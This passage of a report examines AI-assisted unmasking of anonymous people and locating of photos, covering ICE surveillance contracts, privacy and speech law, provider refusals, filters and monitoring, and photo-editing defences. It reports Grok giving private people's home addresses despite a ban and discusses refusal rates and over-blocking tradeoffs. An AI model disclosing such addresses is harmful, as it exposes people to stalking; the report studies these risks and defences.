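The confirmed uses of language models are clerical. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent, includes *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* in its inventory of AI systems. This system summarizes and sorts tips from the public. A tool from the data company Palantir, which FedScoop identifies as ELITE, extracts addresses from criminal records. DHS limits the language model to that task and has officers check the results. These are the department's own descriptions. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI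 Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* also lists a social media analysis tool from the firm NexusXplore. This is closer to deanonymization, but such a tool doesn't necessarily use a reasoning model.

DHS has unmasked accounts mainly through legal orders. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that DHS sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas and recently moved to grand jury subpoenas, which are harder to fight. The files that contractors compile on critics can include a person's employer, Social Security number and vehicle records. When Reddit objected to subpoenas for 11 accounts that had only criticized federal actions, the government withdrew the subpoenas.

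ICE denies trying to suppress speech and says it investigates only credible threats. DHS says death threats against agents have risen by 8,000%, and prosecutors have won convictions over some posts. Defence lawyers told the Journal that most people the government unmasks never face charges.

Contracts show what ICE has paid for, which may differ from what it has received.

- YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports an order worth up to $8.19 million with the contractor Amivero. At $4 per account, that sum would cover an automated search for the owners of about two million accounts, though nothing suggests ICE is spending it that way.
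- Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* describes licences for software from Zignal Labs, intended for real-time analysis in criminal investigations.
- The prison operator Geo Group has a two-year, $121 million contract to locate suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Bounty Hunting Aided by Geo Group’s Surveillance Work* (2026).

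In the last contract, ICE already has a person's name and wants the address, which is the reverse of unmasking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ICE sends each company as many as 50,000 names a month, and that the companies search databases and use AI to find the people.

*UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a May 2025 document that lets ICE contractors work out users' locations, run face recognition, look for deleted posts and write psychological profiles. It also requires them to grade posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that ICE wanted daily reports of "negative references to ICE". The document permits all this, but nobody outside the agency knows how much of it contractors have done. FedScoop's *ICE seeks proprietary data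 and tech* covers an ICE request for technology to monitor up to a million people. The request is even weaker evidence of actual use, since agencies often ask what is on the market and buy nothing.

Purchased data could make all of this more accurate. DHS buys phone locations collected through ads in ordinary apps, according to Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic*. If a model had narrowed Ines's forum account to three nurses, records showing which nurse's phone is near her balcony overnight could identify her. A stalker would find it much harder to get such independent confirmation.

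### Other governments

The clearest sign of a government trying to use a chatbot this way comes from China. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another had asked who organized a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI said the model returned only public information. OpenAI found these attempts because it could read the conversations, which it could not have done if the users had put the same questions to an open-weight model on a government's own computers.

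In Britain, a new police unit scans online discussion of immigration and unrest, and critics say it mixes public safety with political policing, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *How ICE’s plan to monitor social media threatens privacy*. The article does not indicate that the unit uses language models to identify anyone.

### Rescues, war crimes and journalism

Some investigators have very good reasons to identify a place or a person. Since 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, has published objects cropped from the backgrounds of child abuse images, such as a shopping bag or a patterned curtain, and asked the public where they come from. A model could make the first guess in minutes. That speed matters because a delay could leave a child with an abuser, and a wrong guess does little harm if officers check it before acting. But abuse images often show only a room, and DoxBench included no photos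 from inside private homes, so we can't tell from its results how much models would help.

So far, the documented police successes mostly involve face recognition. *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images* (Amir, 2026) reports that Interpol matched 126 suspects among 108,076 faces from propaganda, or about one in 860. *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an officer who posed as a 15-year-old boy on a dating app. According to a police affidavit, investigators used the phone number and face of the man who replied to identify him. Neither account mentions a reasoning model.

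War crimes investigators have for years worked out by hand where photos and videos were taken. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, relying largely on videos of executions, and volunteers identified where several of the killings took place. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, later helped the UN write standards for this kind of evidence. The Center's investigators also co-led the inquiry into ICE's monitoring plans, using public documents.

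Journalists can also misidentify people. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* recounts a 2026 New York Times attempt to name the inventor of Bitcoin. Computerized stylometry gave unsatisfactory results, so the reporter compared vocabulary, hyphenation and British spellings by hand and concluded that the inventor was a computer scientist, who denies it. The inventor's identity has not been confirmed, so nobody can check whether the reporter was right.

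### Employers

Ines's manager could paste her clinic review and some old staff emails into a chatbot and get a name within a minute. There seems to be no public case of an employer using a language model to name the author of an unsigned review or a whistleblower's letter. For now, the risk is inferred, but the inference is strong because employers have tried hard to unmask people by other means.

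In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays asked the bank's security team to find out who had written anonymous letters about a senior hire. The team failed, and in 2018 British regulators fined the chief executive £642,430. In 2022 a US court ordered the review site Glassdoor to identify people who had criticized the toy maker Zuru, which wanted to sue them in New Zealand.

Techdirt argues that people will use AI to analyse authorship because it is quick and cheap, even if it is unreliable. This seems likely at work, where a manager can act on a suspicion without proving it. The manager might also trust the result more than the evidence supports. In Gloire and Mitra's test, similar candidates were the hardest to tell apart, and most of the evidence on newer models comes from people who publish far more than an employee such as a nurse does.

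When a company memo leaks, its author is already known, so analysing its style won't reveal who passed it on. A model that can search the company's files and messages could instead help to establish who had access to it. The Information, citing an unnamed source, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff use a version of ChatGPT in this way. It is unclear whether this has identified any leakers.

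### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is identifiable, even if nobody has identified them yet. A person counts as identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to identify them, given the cost, time and technology available. Ines's forum history can therefore be personal data even if it doesn't include her name.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court held that data stripped of names may fall outside data protection law for a recipient who has no reasonable means of re-identifying the people in it. Cheap AI models make it harder to argue that a recipient lacks such means. For example, a company that shares detailed interviews can no longer assume that identifying the speakers would take a detective several days.

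Identifying an anonymous person uses their personal data. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to do this, must normally tell the person within a month, and must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. A clinic that wrongly recorded a colleague as the author of Ines's review could also break these rules. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, and a separate EU law covers the police and gives them more freedom. EU whistleblower law also protects people who report wrongdoing anonymously and face retaliation once identified.

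Direct bans on re-identification are rare. In Britain it is a crime to re-identify data that an organization has de-identified, unless the organization consents or a defence such as the public interest applies. Ines chose her own username, so this law would not protect her forum account.

The EU AI Act bans indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build a face recognition database and, with exceptions, bars police from using live face recognition in public places. It does not ban working out a location from scenery or an author from a text. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so a lawyer could argue that it covers writing style, but the ban on live identification would still not cover a search through old posts. Tools built for police profiling or for monitoring workers count as high-risk and must meet requirements such as record-keeping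 and human oversight. The Act exempts national security uses.

California residents can tell a business to limit its use of their precise geolocation, the legal category from which DoxBench takes its 1,850-foot limit. This right would probably not help Ines if someone worked out her address from a public photo, because the category covers data from a device and the law excludes much of what people make public themselves. The law also applies only to businesses above a certain size, not to police.

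### Anonymous speech in the United States

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. Many state courts also protect online critics from companies that want to sue them. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey ruling that other courts have followed, a company must try to notify the anonymous user and produce evidence for its claim before a judge will order a website to reveal the user's name.

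These protections apply only when someone asks a court for help. A manager or a federal agent who gets the name from a model doesn't need to go to court, so Ines would have no chance to object. The First Amendment also doesn't bind private employers. Federal labour law protects most private-sector workers who complain together about their working conditions, but it might not cover a review that Ines wrote alone about a job she had already left.

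The government may not punish someone for lawful speech, however it identified them, but proving that it did so is difficult. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to army surveillance from people who could show only that it discouraged them from speaking. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports a challenge to ICE's current programme, and that challenge may face the same obstacle. Maxwell reports that ICE's privacy assessment says the agency will not notify people whose posts it collects, so most of them will never have evidence that the monitoring harmed them.

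The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies may keep on how citizens and permanent residents use their First Amendment rights. A daily log of negative posts looks like such a record, but the Act makes an exception for authorized law enforcement.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) requires police to get a warrant before demanding a week of someone's location history from a phone company, but it did not address buying similar records from a data broker. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that AI makes this gap more serious because it can assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a picture of a person's life.

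### How far investigators should go

Investigative use is easiest to justify when a serious crime has already happened and police are searching for one person. If they have a photo of a missing child, a model can do in three minutes what would take them three days, and the delay would benefit no one. The Spokesman-Review notes that purchased data can also yield valuable intelligence on terrorists and foreign adversaries. Officers also face threats, some from people who hide behind usernames.

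The case for limits is about searches that start with a crowd. heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* contrasts analysing one photo as evidence of a serious crime with using the same tool to build a location database. In a large search, even a low error rate produces hundreds of wrong names, and the searcher may choose targets for their opinions. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* that ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes.

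Maxwell reports that in June 2026, two ICE agents approached a woman working at a New York polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post naming the agent who had shot Renee Good, and asked her to delete the post. DHS later alleged that she had published his home address, which she denies. Prosecutors have reportedly not charged her. There is no sign that the agents needed AI to find her, but an easier way to identify people would make many more such visits possible.

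High cost used to limit these searches even without a rule. A reasonable replacement would be to treat a name obtained from a model like one obtained by subpoena. An agency would have to state its suspicion before searching, keep a record of the search, and get a judge's approval. If a life was at risk, the approval could come afterwards. Police could still look for a missing child, but a search for everyone who had criticized an agency would not meet the suspicion requirement. The rule would be hard to enforce because no outsider would know about a search run on an agency's own computers, whereas Reddit knew about the subpoenas and could object.

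## What model providers do to prevent it

A company that runs a chatbot can intervene where a court can't, because every request passes through its computers. It can adopt a usage policy that bans attempts to identify anonymous people, train its models to refuse such requests, filter requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. How many attempts these measures stop varies by company, product and even model version.

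### What the usage policies ban

In 2025 the main developers all had published rules on privacy, some much more detailed than others.

- OpenAI banned monitoring or profiling people, or compiling their private information, without authorization. It also banned face recognition databases built without consent.
- Anthropic banned tracking someone's physical location without consent, face recognition, and collecting private contact details without permission.
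- Google banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using biometric data without any consent the law requires.
- xAI banned violating a person's privacy but gave little detail.
- Meta, whose Llama models anyone can download, banned inferring private or sensitive information about people, including their identity, unless the user had a legal right to do so.

None of these policies banned all requests to work out where a photo was taken or who wrote a text. Whether such a request broke the rules depended mostly on consent and purpose, which a model can't check. If someone uploads a photo of the view from Ines's balcony, the model has no way to verify whether the user is Ines or her former partner.

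A rule also achieves little unless the company builds it into the product. Despite xAI's ban, Grok gave reporters current home addresses for ten of 33 private people.

Usage policies bind a company's customers, so only the law would limit a company that runs its own model on its own users' pictures. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that social media platforms might make money from locations they infer this way.

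### Why faces and places get different treatment

Chatbots usually refuse to name a private person from a face but will often say where a photo was taken. OpenAI made this distinction in April 2025, when users were showing how well o3 could locate their pictures. In PCMag's *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025), a spokesperson said that the ability could help with accessibility, research and emergency response. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had added safeguards "intended to prohibit the model from identifying private individuals in images", had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, and monitored for abuse. The statement did not say that models should refuse to locate photos.

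Refusals to identify people by their faces started earlier. OpenAI reported in its 2023 system card (a safety report published with a model) that GPT-4V, its first widely available model that could read images, refused more than 98% of requests to name people in photos. OpenAI ran that test itself and has long since replaced the model. In 2024 Anthropic published the standing instructions for its Claude chatbot. Claude was to act as if it could not recognize faces, but it could use a name that appeared in the picture, such as one on a badge.

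The law explains part of the difference. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. An Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting face geometry and lets people sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such lawsuit. A location worked out from road signs and rooftops has no comparable protection.

Face requests are also easier to judge than location requests. Naming a stranger from a face always identifies a person, so a developer can write a simple rule against it and accept the drawbacks. For example, blind people who tested GPT-4V wanted to know about the faces of the people they met. Most questions about where a photo was taken, however, probably concern a beach, a film set or an old family picture, and answering them harms nobody.

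That reasoning fails when the photo shows somebody's home. Ines's former partner already knows her name and face, and he could find her from the street name under her balcony.

### How often models refuse to name an author

Models seldom refuse to name the writer of a text, though this identifies a person just as naming a face does. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models tested, but still refused on under 2% of texts through the API. When "anonymous" answers are also counted, the two models named nobody for 6.9% and 6.0% of texts. Most of the "anonymous" answers cited a lack of evidence. Of 162 replies in which Fable 5.2 refused or answered "anonymous", only 50 mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

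Fable 5.2 refused far more often through Claude Code than through the API. It left 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments unanswered through Claude Code, compared with 14 through the API. Desai and colleagues then compared Claude Code and the API on 500 public peer reviews and 500 Reddit comments, asking only who wrote each text. In the table, "couldn't tell" means the model replied that any name would be a guess.

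| Texts and access | Named someone | Correct | Refused | Couldn't tell | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, API | 294 | 128 | 22 | 168 | 16 |
| Reviews, Claude Code | 64 | 47 | 205 | 218 | 13 |
| Reddit, API | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 | 1 |
| Reddit, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 | 0 |

It isn't clear why the two differ so much. The researchers had replaced Claude Code's usual instructions with their own and switched off its tools, so neither explains the difference. Both samples contain a higher proportion of writers familiar to the model than the full collections do, and through Claude Code it often refused to identify even those writers, so many of these refusals probably protected people it could have named.

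Refusals removed a larger share of wrong names than of correct ones. On the reviews, wrong names fell by 90% (from 166 to 17) and correct ones by 63%. On Reddit, wrong names fell by 91% and correct ones by 86%. This reduces the risk of false accusations, but it also makes the remaining names more believable, since the share that were correct rose from 44% to 73% on the reviews and from 53% to 65% on Reddit.

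The stated reasons fit this pattern. Fable 5.2 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person in 422 of its 443 Reddit refusals, anonymity in two and privacy in six. On the reviews it mentioned the reviewer's anonymity more often, in 78 of 205 refusals. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if it refuses mainly to avoid naming the wrong person, a more accurate successor will have less reason to refuse. To protect people whose writing it can recognize, a model has to refuse because the correct name would expose them.

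Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing. The researchers take the Claude Code result as evidence that developers can already make their models refuse more of these requests.

### How often models refuse to locate a photo

In DoxBench, Claude Opus 4 gave a usable address for 16% of photos, against 78% for GPT-5. The Claude models answered so rarely that Luo and colleagues left them out of their comparison between reasoning models and untrained people. The researchers counted only addresses given in a set format, so a missing address could mean that the model refused, didn't know or made a formatting mistake. Still, a gap this large between models of similar ability suggests that developers can choose how freely their models answer.

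Whether a model refuses to locate a photo can change with an update. In the GeoGuessr tests by Mao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 often declined to guess, while the later GPT-5.4 answered for all 80 new locations. A refusal from one model is therefore little evidence that the next version will refuse too.

Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that models avoid sensitive clues, such as house numbers or licence plates, when they do answer. They found no built-in mechanism for this.

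There is less evidence on agents that search the web for a person. Lermen and colleagues used such an agent to try to identify 33 interviewed scientists, and it gave no name for 22. They count refusals together with failed searches, so the safeguards may have stopped many of those 22 searches or hardly any.

### Filters

A filter is separate software that checks a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. In the main authorship test, researchers asked Fable 5.2 to name the author of each of 2,937 public peer reviews, Reddit comments and research papers. Anthropic's filters blocked 20 of the reviews, three of the comments and one of the papers, less than 1% of the total.

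The blocked texts were mostly peer reviews. If attempts to unmask people had triggered the filter, it should have blocked Reddit comments at least as often, since their authors use pseudonyms. The scientific subject matter may have triggered it instead, but Desai and colleagues don't report the cause.

### The same question from different people

Deanonymization is hard to prevent by training models to refuse requests, because it consists of ordinary tasks. The system that Lermen and colleagues built summarizes what a person has written, searches for similar profiles and compares the closest ones. Recruiters do much the same with job applications, librarians do it to work out whether two authors called J. Martin are the same person, and forum moderators do it to catch banned users who have come back. A chatbot that refused every request that might help to identify someone would have to refuse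 to summarize, search or compare, which would make it useless to them and to most other customers.

Locating photos also has many good uses. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues mention disaster response, navigation and geography teaching in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. Asking a model where her balcony photo was taken is also the easiest way for Ines to learn what it reveals, but a model that refuses to locate the photo for her former partner will also refuse to do it for her.

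This problem is worse when abuse is rare. Suppose one in every 10,000 photo-location requests comes from a stalker, and a filter blocks 90% of those requests and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 from stalkers and 9,999 from everyone else, or about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what a blocked user loses. A tourist who can't find out which beach is in a picture loses very little, so a 1% error rate might be acceptable to protect 90 people. A filter this inaccurate can justify giving a less helpful answer, but harsher measures, such as closing all 10,089 accounts or reporting their owners to the police, would be unfair without more evidence.

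### Watching for patterns

Providers can find more evidence of a user's motives by looking at an account's activity over time. A single question about a street scene doesn't reveal why the user is asking, but forty questions in a month about photos of the same woman can suggest a motive, as can 10,000 forum histories put through the same three steps in a weekend. OpenAI's 2025 ban on accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities shows that a company can act on what it sees in conversations.

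Monitoring works best against bulk searches. An immigration agency or data broker that used a commercial model to identify the members of a whole forum would leave an obvious record. Monitoring is less effective against a former partner, who may need only one answer and would have it before anyone reviewed the account.

Monitoring also intrudes on privacy. To find a stalker, the company has to scan the conversations of people who use the same chatbot to talk about their health, their marriages or how to leave a violent home. Customers with confidential material often want the provider to store none of it. Desai and colleagues, for example, sent texts for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only to hosts that stored no data. This protects the people in the texts from leaks, but it also means the host has no history to check for abuse.

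### Contextual integrity

A model could name only the country or city where a photo was taken, depending on what the photo shows, instead of giving an exact address or refusing to answer. The usual argument for this comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to the theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, because no information is private or public in itself. A person's neighbours can know where she lives without violating her privacy, but a model that tells a stranger who saw her photo breaks the expectations under which she posted it.

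*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a benchmark of 1,200 photos from existing public collections. Annotators answered seven questions about each photo, such as whether the photographer meant to show the place and whether a face was visible. In the last question, they chose how much a model should reveal: nothing useful, the country or city, or the exact place. The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken and compared the level of detail in the answers with the annotators' choices.

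The best model, o3, gave the right amount of detail for 49.7% of photos, compared with 33.3% expected from picking a level at random. GPT-5 revealed too much for 47.6%. Models also sometimes revealed too little. In one illustrative example, a model declines to locate a photo taken beside the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas because a person is prominent in it. In another, the model names the parliament building in Kyiv where a protest took place, which could help someone track down the protesters.

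Some models were much better at choosing the right level than at keeping to it in their answers. When Yang and colleagues made the question multiple choice, GPT-5 picked the annotators' answer for 64.7% of photos, but its free-form answers matched for only 45.3%. Part of that gap arose because the multiple-choice prompt included a summary of the annotators' guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4 was also given the guidelines and scored about the same both ways (47.8% and 49.3%).

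The benchmark measures agreement with guidelines that the researchers wrote. These told annotators to withhold the location by default for photos of children, unlawful acts and politically sensitive events. After training, two annotators agreed closely on how much to reveal (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which shows that the guidelines are clear but not that the public agrees with them. A journalist checking whether a video of a protest is genuine needs to know the location, but the benchmark counts revealing it as a violation.

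Nissenbaum's theory also covers who receives the information and why. The benchmark is based only on the picture, because a model usually has no other information. It therefore can't show whether a model should respond differently to two people who ask about the same balcony.

### Teaching a model to say less

Telling a model to be discreet does little. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several controls on four small open models, using the photos and labels from Yang and colleagues. These are the results for two of the models.

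| Model and control | Right amount | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no control | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, written privacy policy | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, steering | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, extra training | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, no control | 38.7% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, written privacy policy | 35.4% | 23.9% | 40.7% |
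| Llama 3.2 11B, steering | 54.3% | 28.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, extra training | 60.5% | 12.3% | 27.2% |

Adding a written privacy policy to the prompt barely changed Qwen's answers. It made Llama more cautious about everything, which reduced the errors it made from too little caution but increased those from too much.

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Chen and colleagues found that this activity partly revealed the right level of detail before the model began its answer. A simple statistical test on the activity picked the right level for 54% to 59% of photos, whereas the models' actual answers had the right level for 28% to 47%. Their system first makes this prediction, then steers the model towards less detail if the location should stay private and towards more if an exact answer is fine. It does not steer the model in intermediate cases.

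Extra training on examples of suitable answers reduced excessive disclosure the most, but it also made more answers needlessly vague. That is probably the better tradeoff for a company worried about stalkers. Even with this training, the models revealed too much for about one photo in eight, and larger commercial models may respond differently.

A coarser answer may also still be too precise. Yang and colleagues treat the country and the city as one level. Knowing the country would barely help Ines's former partner find her, but the name of the port town might be all he needs.

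### Stricter rules for homes

A narrower rule would have models withhold the street and town whenever a photo shows a private home. It would protect people where revealing the location does lasting harm, and would rarely affect tourists. Providers could start from DoxBench's definition of a home, which includes porches and fenced yards.

The tests so far show little about how well this would work. Only about 2.5% of the photos in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues are of private spaces, and 0.2% are of the inside of one. A model could therefore score well on this benchmark and still give away people's addresses.

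The rule would also miss pictures that don't look like homes. Ines's photo might show only a ferry, a shop sign and the leaves of a potted plant, which could pass for a view from a café. In an example from PCMag, o3 traced a photo of a library book to the University of Melbourne by reading a code on its label. That photo wouldn't trigger a rule about homes or faces, but it could reveal where a student spends her evenings.

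### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on users accessing the model through a company. With open weights, the person who runs the model decides which safeguards to keep, and no provider monitors its use. Meta's licence for Llama forbids misuse, but Meta can't see what people do with the copies they download. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use.

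DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the authorship tests, named the writers of only about 5% of the Reddit comments. So for now, commercial models are much better at identifying an author from a single text, and their developers can still tighten their rules. But when Wen and Li tested how well models identify people from interviews using web search, open-weight models were already among the best.

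Developers of open models can still limit what they release. They could train a model to match the detail of its answer to what the photo shows, as Chen and colleagues did, which would give people some protection from casual users who run the model unchanged. They could also leave personal material out of the training data so that the model can't recall it. But an agent with web search can look up much of what the model lacks, and then only the companies that run the search engines and websites it uses could notice the attempt to identify someone.

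## Protecting photos, posts and datasets

Before Ines posts her balcony photo, she can control what is in it. Afterwards, anyone can save a copy and try it on any model they choose, including new ones, so a defence that works today may fail next year.

### Covering or removing the clues

Removing a photo's metadata is free, takes seconds and deletes the GPS coordinates, which are the most precise clue to where it was taken. Many social networks do this automatically, but a photo sent as an email attachment usually keeps its metadata. Even without metadata, a model can sometimes work out the location from the scenery. Shi and colleagues removed the metadata from all their photos, and Gemini-3-Flash still placed about a quarter of them within a kilometre.

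Ines might then consider covering the shop sign across the road. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this and several alternatives on 172 DoxBench photos. They had o3 find the clues in each photo, chose one that was small and revealing, and altered only that clue. Then they asked o3 for the location again.

| Change to the clue | Right city | Right street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 13.4% |
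| White patch | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| Blur | 24.0% | 10.1% |
| Removal, with the gap filled in | 22.1% | 11.9% |
| Replacement with something misleading or less telling | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| Addition of a misleading clue | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Whichever of the last three moved o3's guess furthest | 9.4% | 3.1% |

(The blur may have been too weak to matter. The paper gives its strength as 0.1, which would be invisible if measured in pixels.)

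Hiding one clue did little to hide a photo's location because the model used the others. In one example, a model still named Columbus, Ohio, after the researchers removed a Tiffany & Co. shopfront from a photo. When they added a plaque naming José Martí, the Cuban poet, the model changed its guess to Coral Gables, Florida.

The edits also worked on seven models that were not used to design them. GPT-5's accuracy on cities fell from 32% to 9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 45% to 12%. Twenty volunteers judged 85.4% of the edited photos and 98.1% of the originals to be natural.

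### Invisible changes

An older approach adds faint noise to the pixels instead of changing the scene. Software tunes the noise until an image-recognition model represents the photo differently. The defender can't tune it on the attacker's model, so the software uses an openly available one and relies on the noise affecting the attacker's model too.

GeoShield is the usual point of comparison for this approach, but its results vary widely. *GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the share of photos that GPT-5.1 placed within 1 km from 29.6% to 3.1%. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut Claude Opus 4.5's share only from 19.4% to 17.1%. Both teams were promoting their own defences.

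GeoShield's changes are also clearly visible. Yan and colleagues scored how much of a photo's content survived, with 1 meaning all of it, and GeoShield got 0.267, so it may have protected those photos largely by degrading their content.

Wang and colleagues get better-looking results by making the changes inside an image generator, which slightly alters texture and shape instead of adding noise. They tune the changes using GeoCLIP, a model trained to match photos with coordinates. On DoxBench photos of people at home, the method cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's guesses that fell within 1 km of the true location to 2.3%. Three expert raters gave the altered photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness. Each photo took two minutes to process on a high-end gaming graphics card.

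The method hides a photo's street much better than its city. Claude Opus 4.5 still placed 36% of the protected photos within 25 km of their true location, down from 57% without protection. That is a serious weakness for someone hiding in a small town from a former partner.

Compression also weakens the protection. When Wang and colleagues shrank and compressed some of the most exposed photos, as a social network would, the share that Claude placed within 1 km rose from 0% to 10%, compared with 23% for unprotected photos. They concluded that the protection held because the average error had grown. After cleaning with software designed to remove such changes, the share was 13%, compared with 20% for unprotected photos cleaned the same way. An attacker who suspects a hidden defence can therefore undo much of it.

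### Editing a photo to mislead

Several newer systems edit the clues and then check the result with a model, as Xu and colleagues did.

*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated system with the same name, uses one AI agent to find location clues and another to edit them. The editing agent can erase or replace an object, change lettering, add a decoy, restyle the background or add faint noise. The system undoes any edit that changes the main subject or alters the picture too much. It stops when the first agent names the wrong country or after 20 rounds.

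GeoShift, a defence by Shi and colleagues, picks a false location with a similar climate, landscape and building density, then changes about three details so that they all point there. In their example, a photo of a tall ship in San Diego gets a new ship's name, new lettering and an Australian flag, and the model places it in Sydney.

GeoEdit, by Yan and colleagues, also learns from its earlier successes and failures. *VEILLENS* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) gives more control to the user, who decides how much the photo may reveal and can reject any proposed edit.

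| Defence | Attacker and measure | Undefended | Defended | With GeoShield instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCloak, Wu and colleagues | Average of 11 attackers, right city | 41.2% | 9.9% | 19.7% |
| GeoCloak, Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, right city | 44.6% | 11.8% | not tested |
| GeoShift, Shi and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash, within 1 km | 25.7% | 3.8% | not tested |
| GeoEdit, Yan and colleagues | GPT-5.1, within 1 km | 29.6% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
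| VeilLens, Jin and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, within 0.5 km | 40.2% | 14.6% | 25.2% |

The results in these rows come from different photos and measures, so they can't be used to rank the defences. VeilLens, for instance, was tested on 500 dashcam pictures of European cities, which are full of street-level clues.

These systems damage photos much less than GeoShield does. Two raters gave Wu and colleagues' edited pictures 4.43 out of 5 for overall quality and GeoShield's 2.53. GeoEdit scored 0.944 on the measure where GeoShield scored 0.267.

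The edits still work well after compression, because a changed street sign is still changed in a smaller file. GPT-5-mini placed 2.48% of GeoShift's photos within 1 km both before and after compression. For Wu and colleagues' GeoCloak, compression raised five models' average city-level accuracy only from 11.1% to 11.5%. The evidence for GeoEdit is weaker because Yan and colleagues' figures conflict. They measured the effect of compression by median error, which they report as 5,241 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro before compression. But they also report that 58.8% of that model's guesses were within 2,500 km, which would put the median for the same guesses below 2,500 km.

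GeoShift costs about 6 cents and takes about 36 seconds per photo, while Wu and colleagues' system typically costs 32 cents and takes eight minutes. Both normally send the original photo to an AI company, which is a privacy drawback. Wu and colleagues also built a version entirely from open models, which a user could run privately. On one set of photos, this version cut accuracy at identifying the city from 24.1% to 7.4%, while the main version cut it to 4.0%.

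Someone without any of these tools could ask an image editor to hide the location. In Jin and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 worked nearly as well as VeilLens (17.4% of photos were still located within 0.5 km), though it altered almost every pixel. A similar request did worse in Yan and colleagues' test, where GPT-5.1 still placed 18.3% of photos within 1 km. Checking and editing again helps a lot. Over three rounds of VeilLens on 100 photos, the share located within 1 km fell from 29% to 13%, then 8%, then 5%.

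Shi and colleagues read the attacking model's reasoning in the cases where GeoShift failed. In 65% of them, the model had detected that the clues conflicted and discarded the false ones. In the rest, the scene had some distinctive feature that small edits couldn't hide. An attacker who asks for three guesses also does better. At least one of GPT-5-mini's three guesses was within 25 km for 27% of the protected photos, compared with 9% with a single guess.

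Edits to several photos of the same place can also contradict each other. If Ines edits five balcony pictures separately, one may point to Norway and another to Chile, and anyone who compares them will see that something is wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest making all the photos point to the same false location, but they haven't tested this.

Editing a photo also raises an ethical problem because it misrepresents the scene. This matters a great deal in a picture of a protest or an accident, though little in a picture of a cat.

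Ines would do better not to post the balcony view. If she wants to show her plants, she can photograph them against a blank wall. She can post photos from a day out after she gets home, so that they reveal only where she has been.

### Rewriting a text

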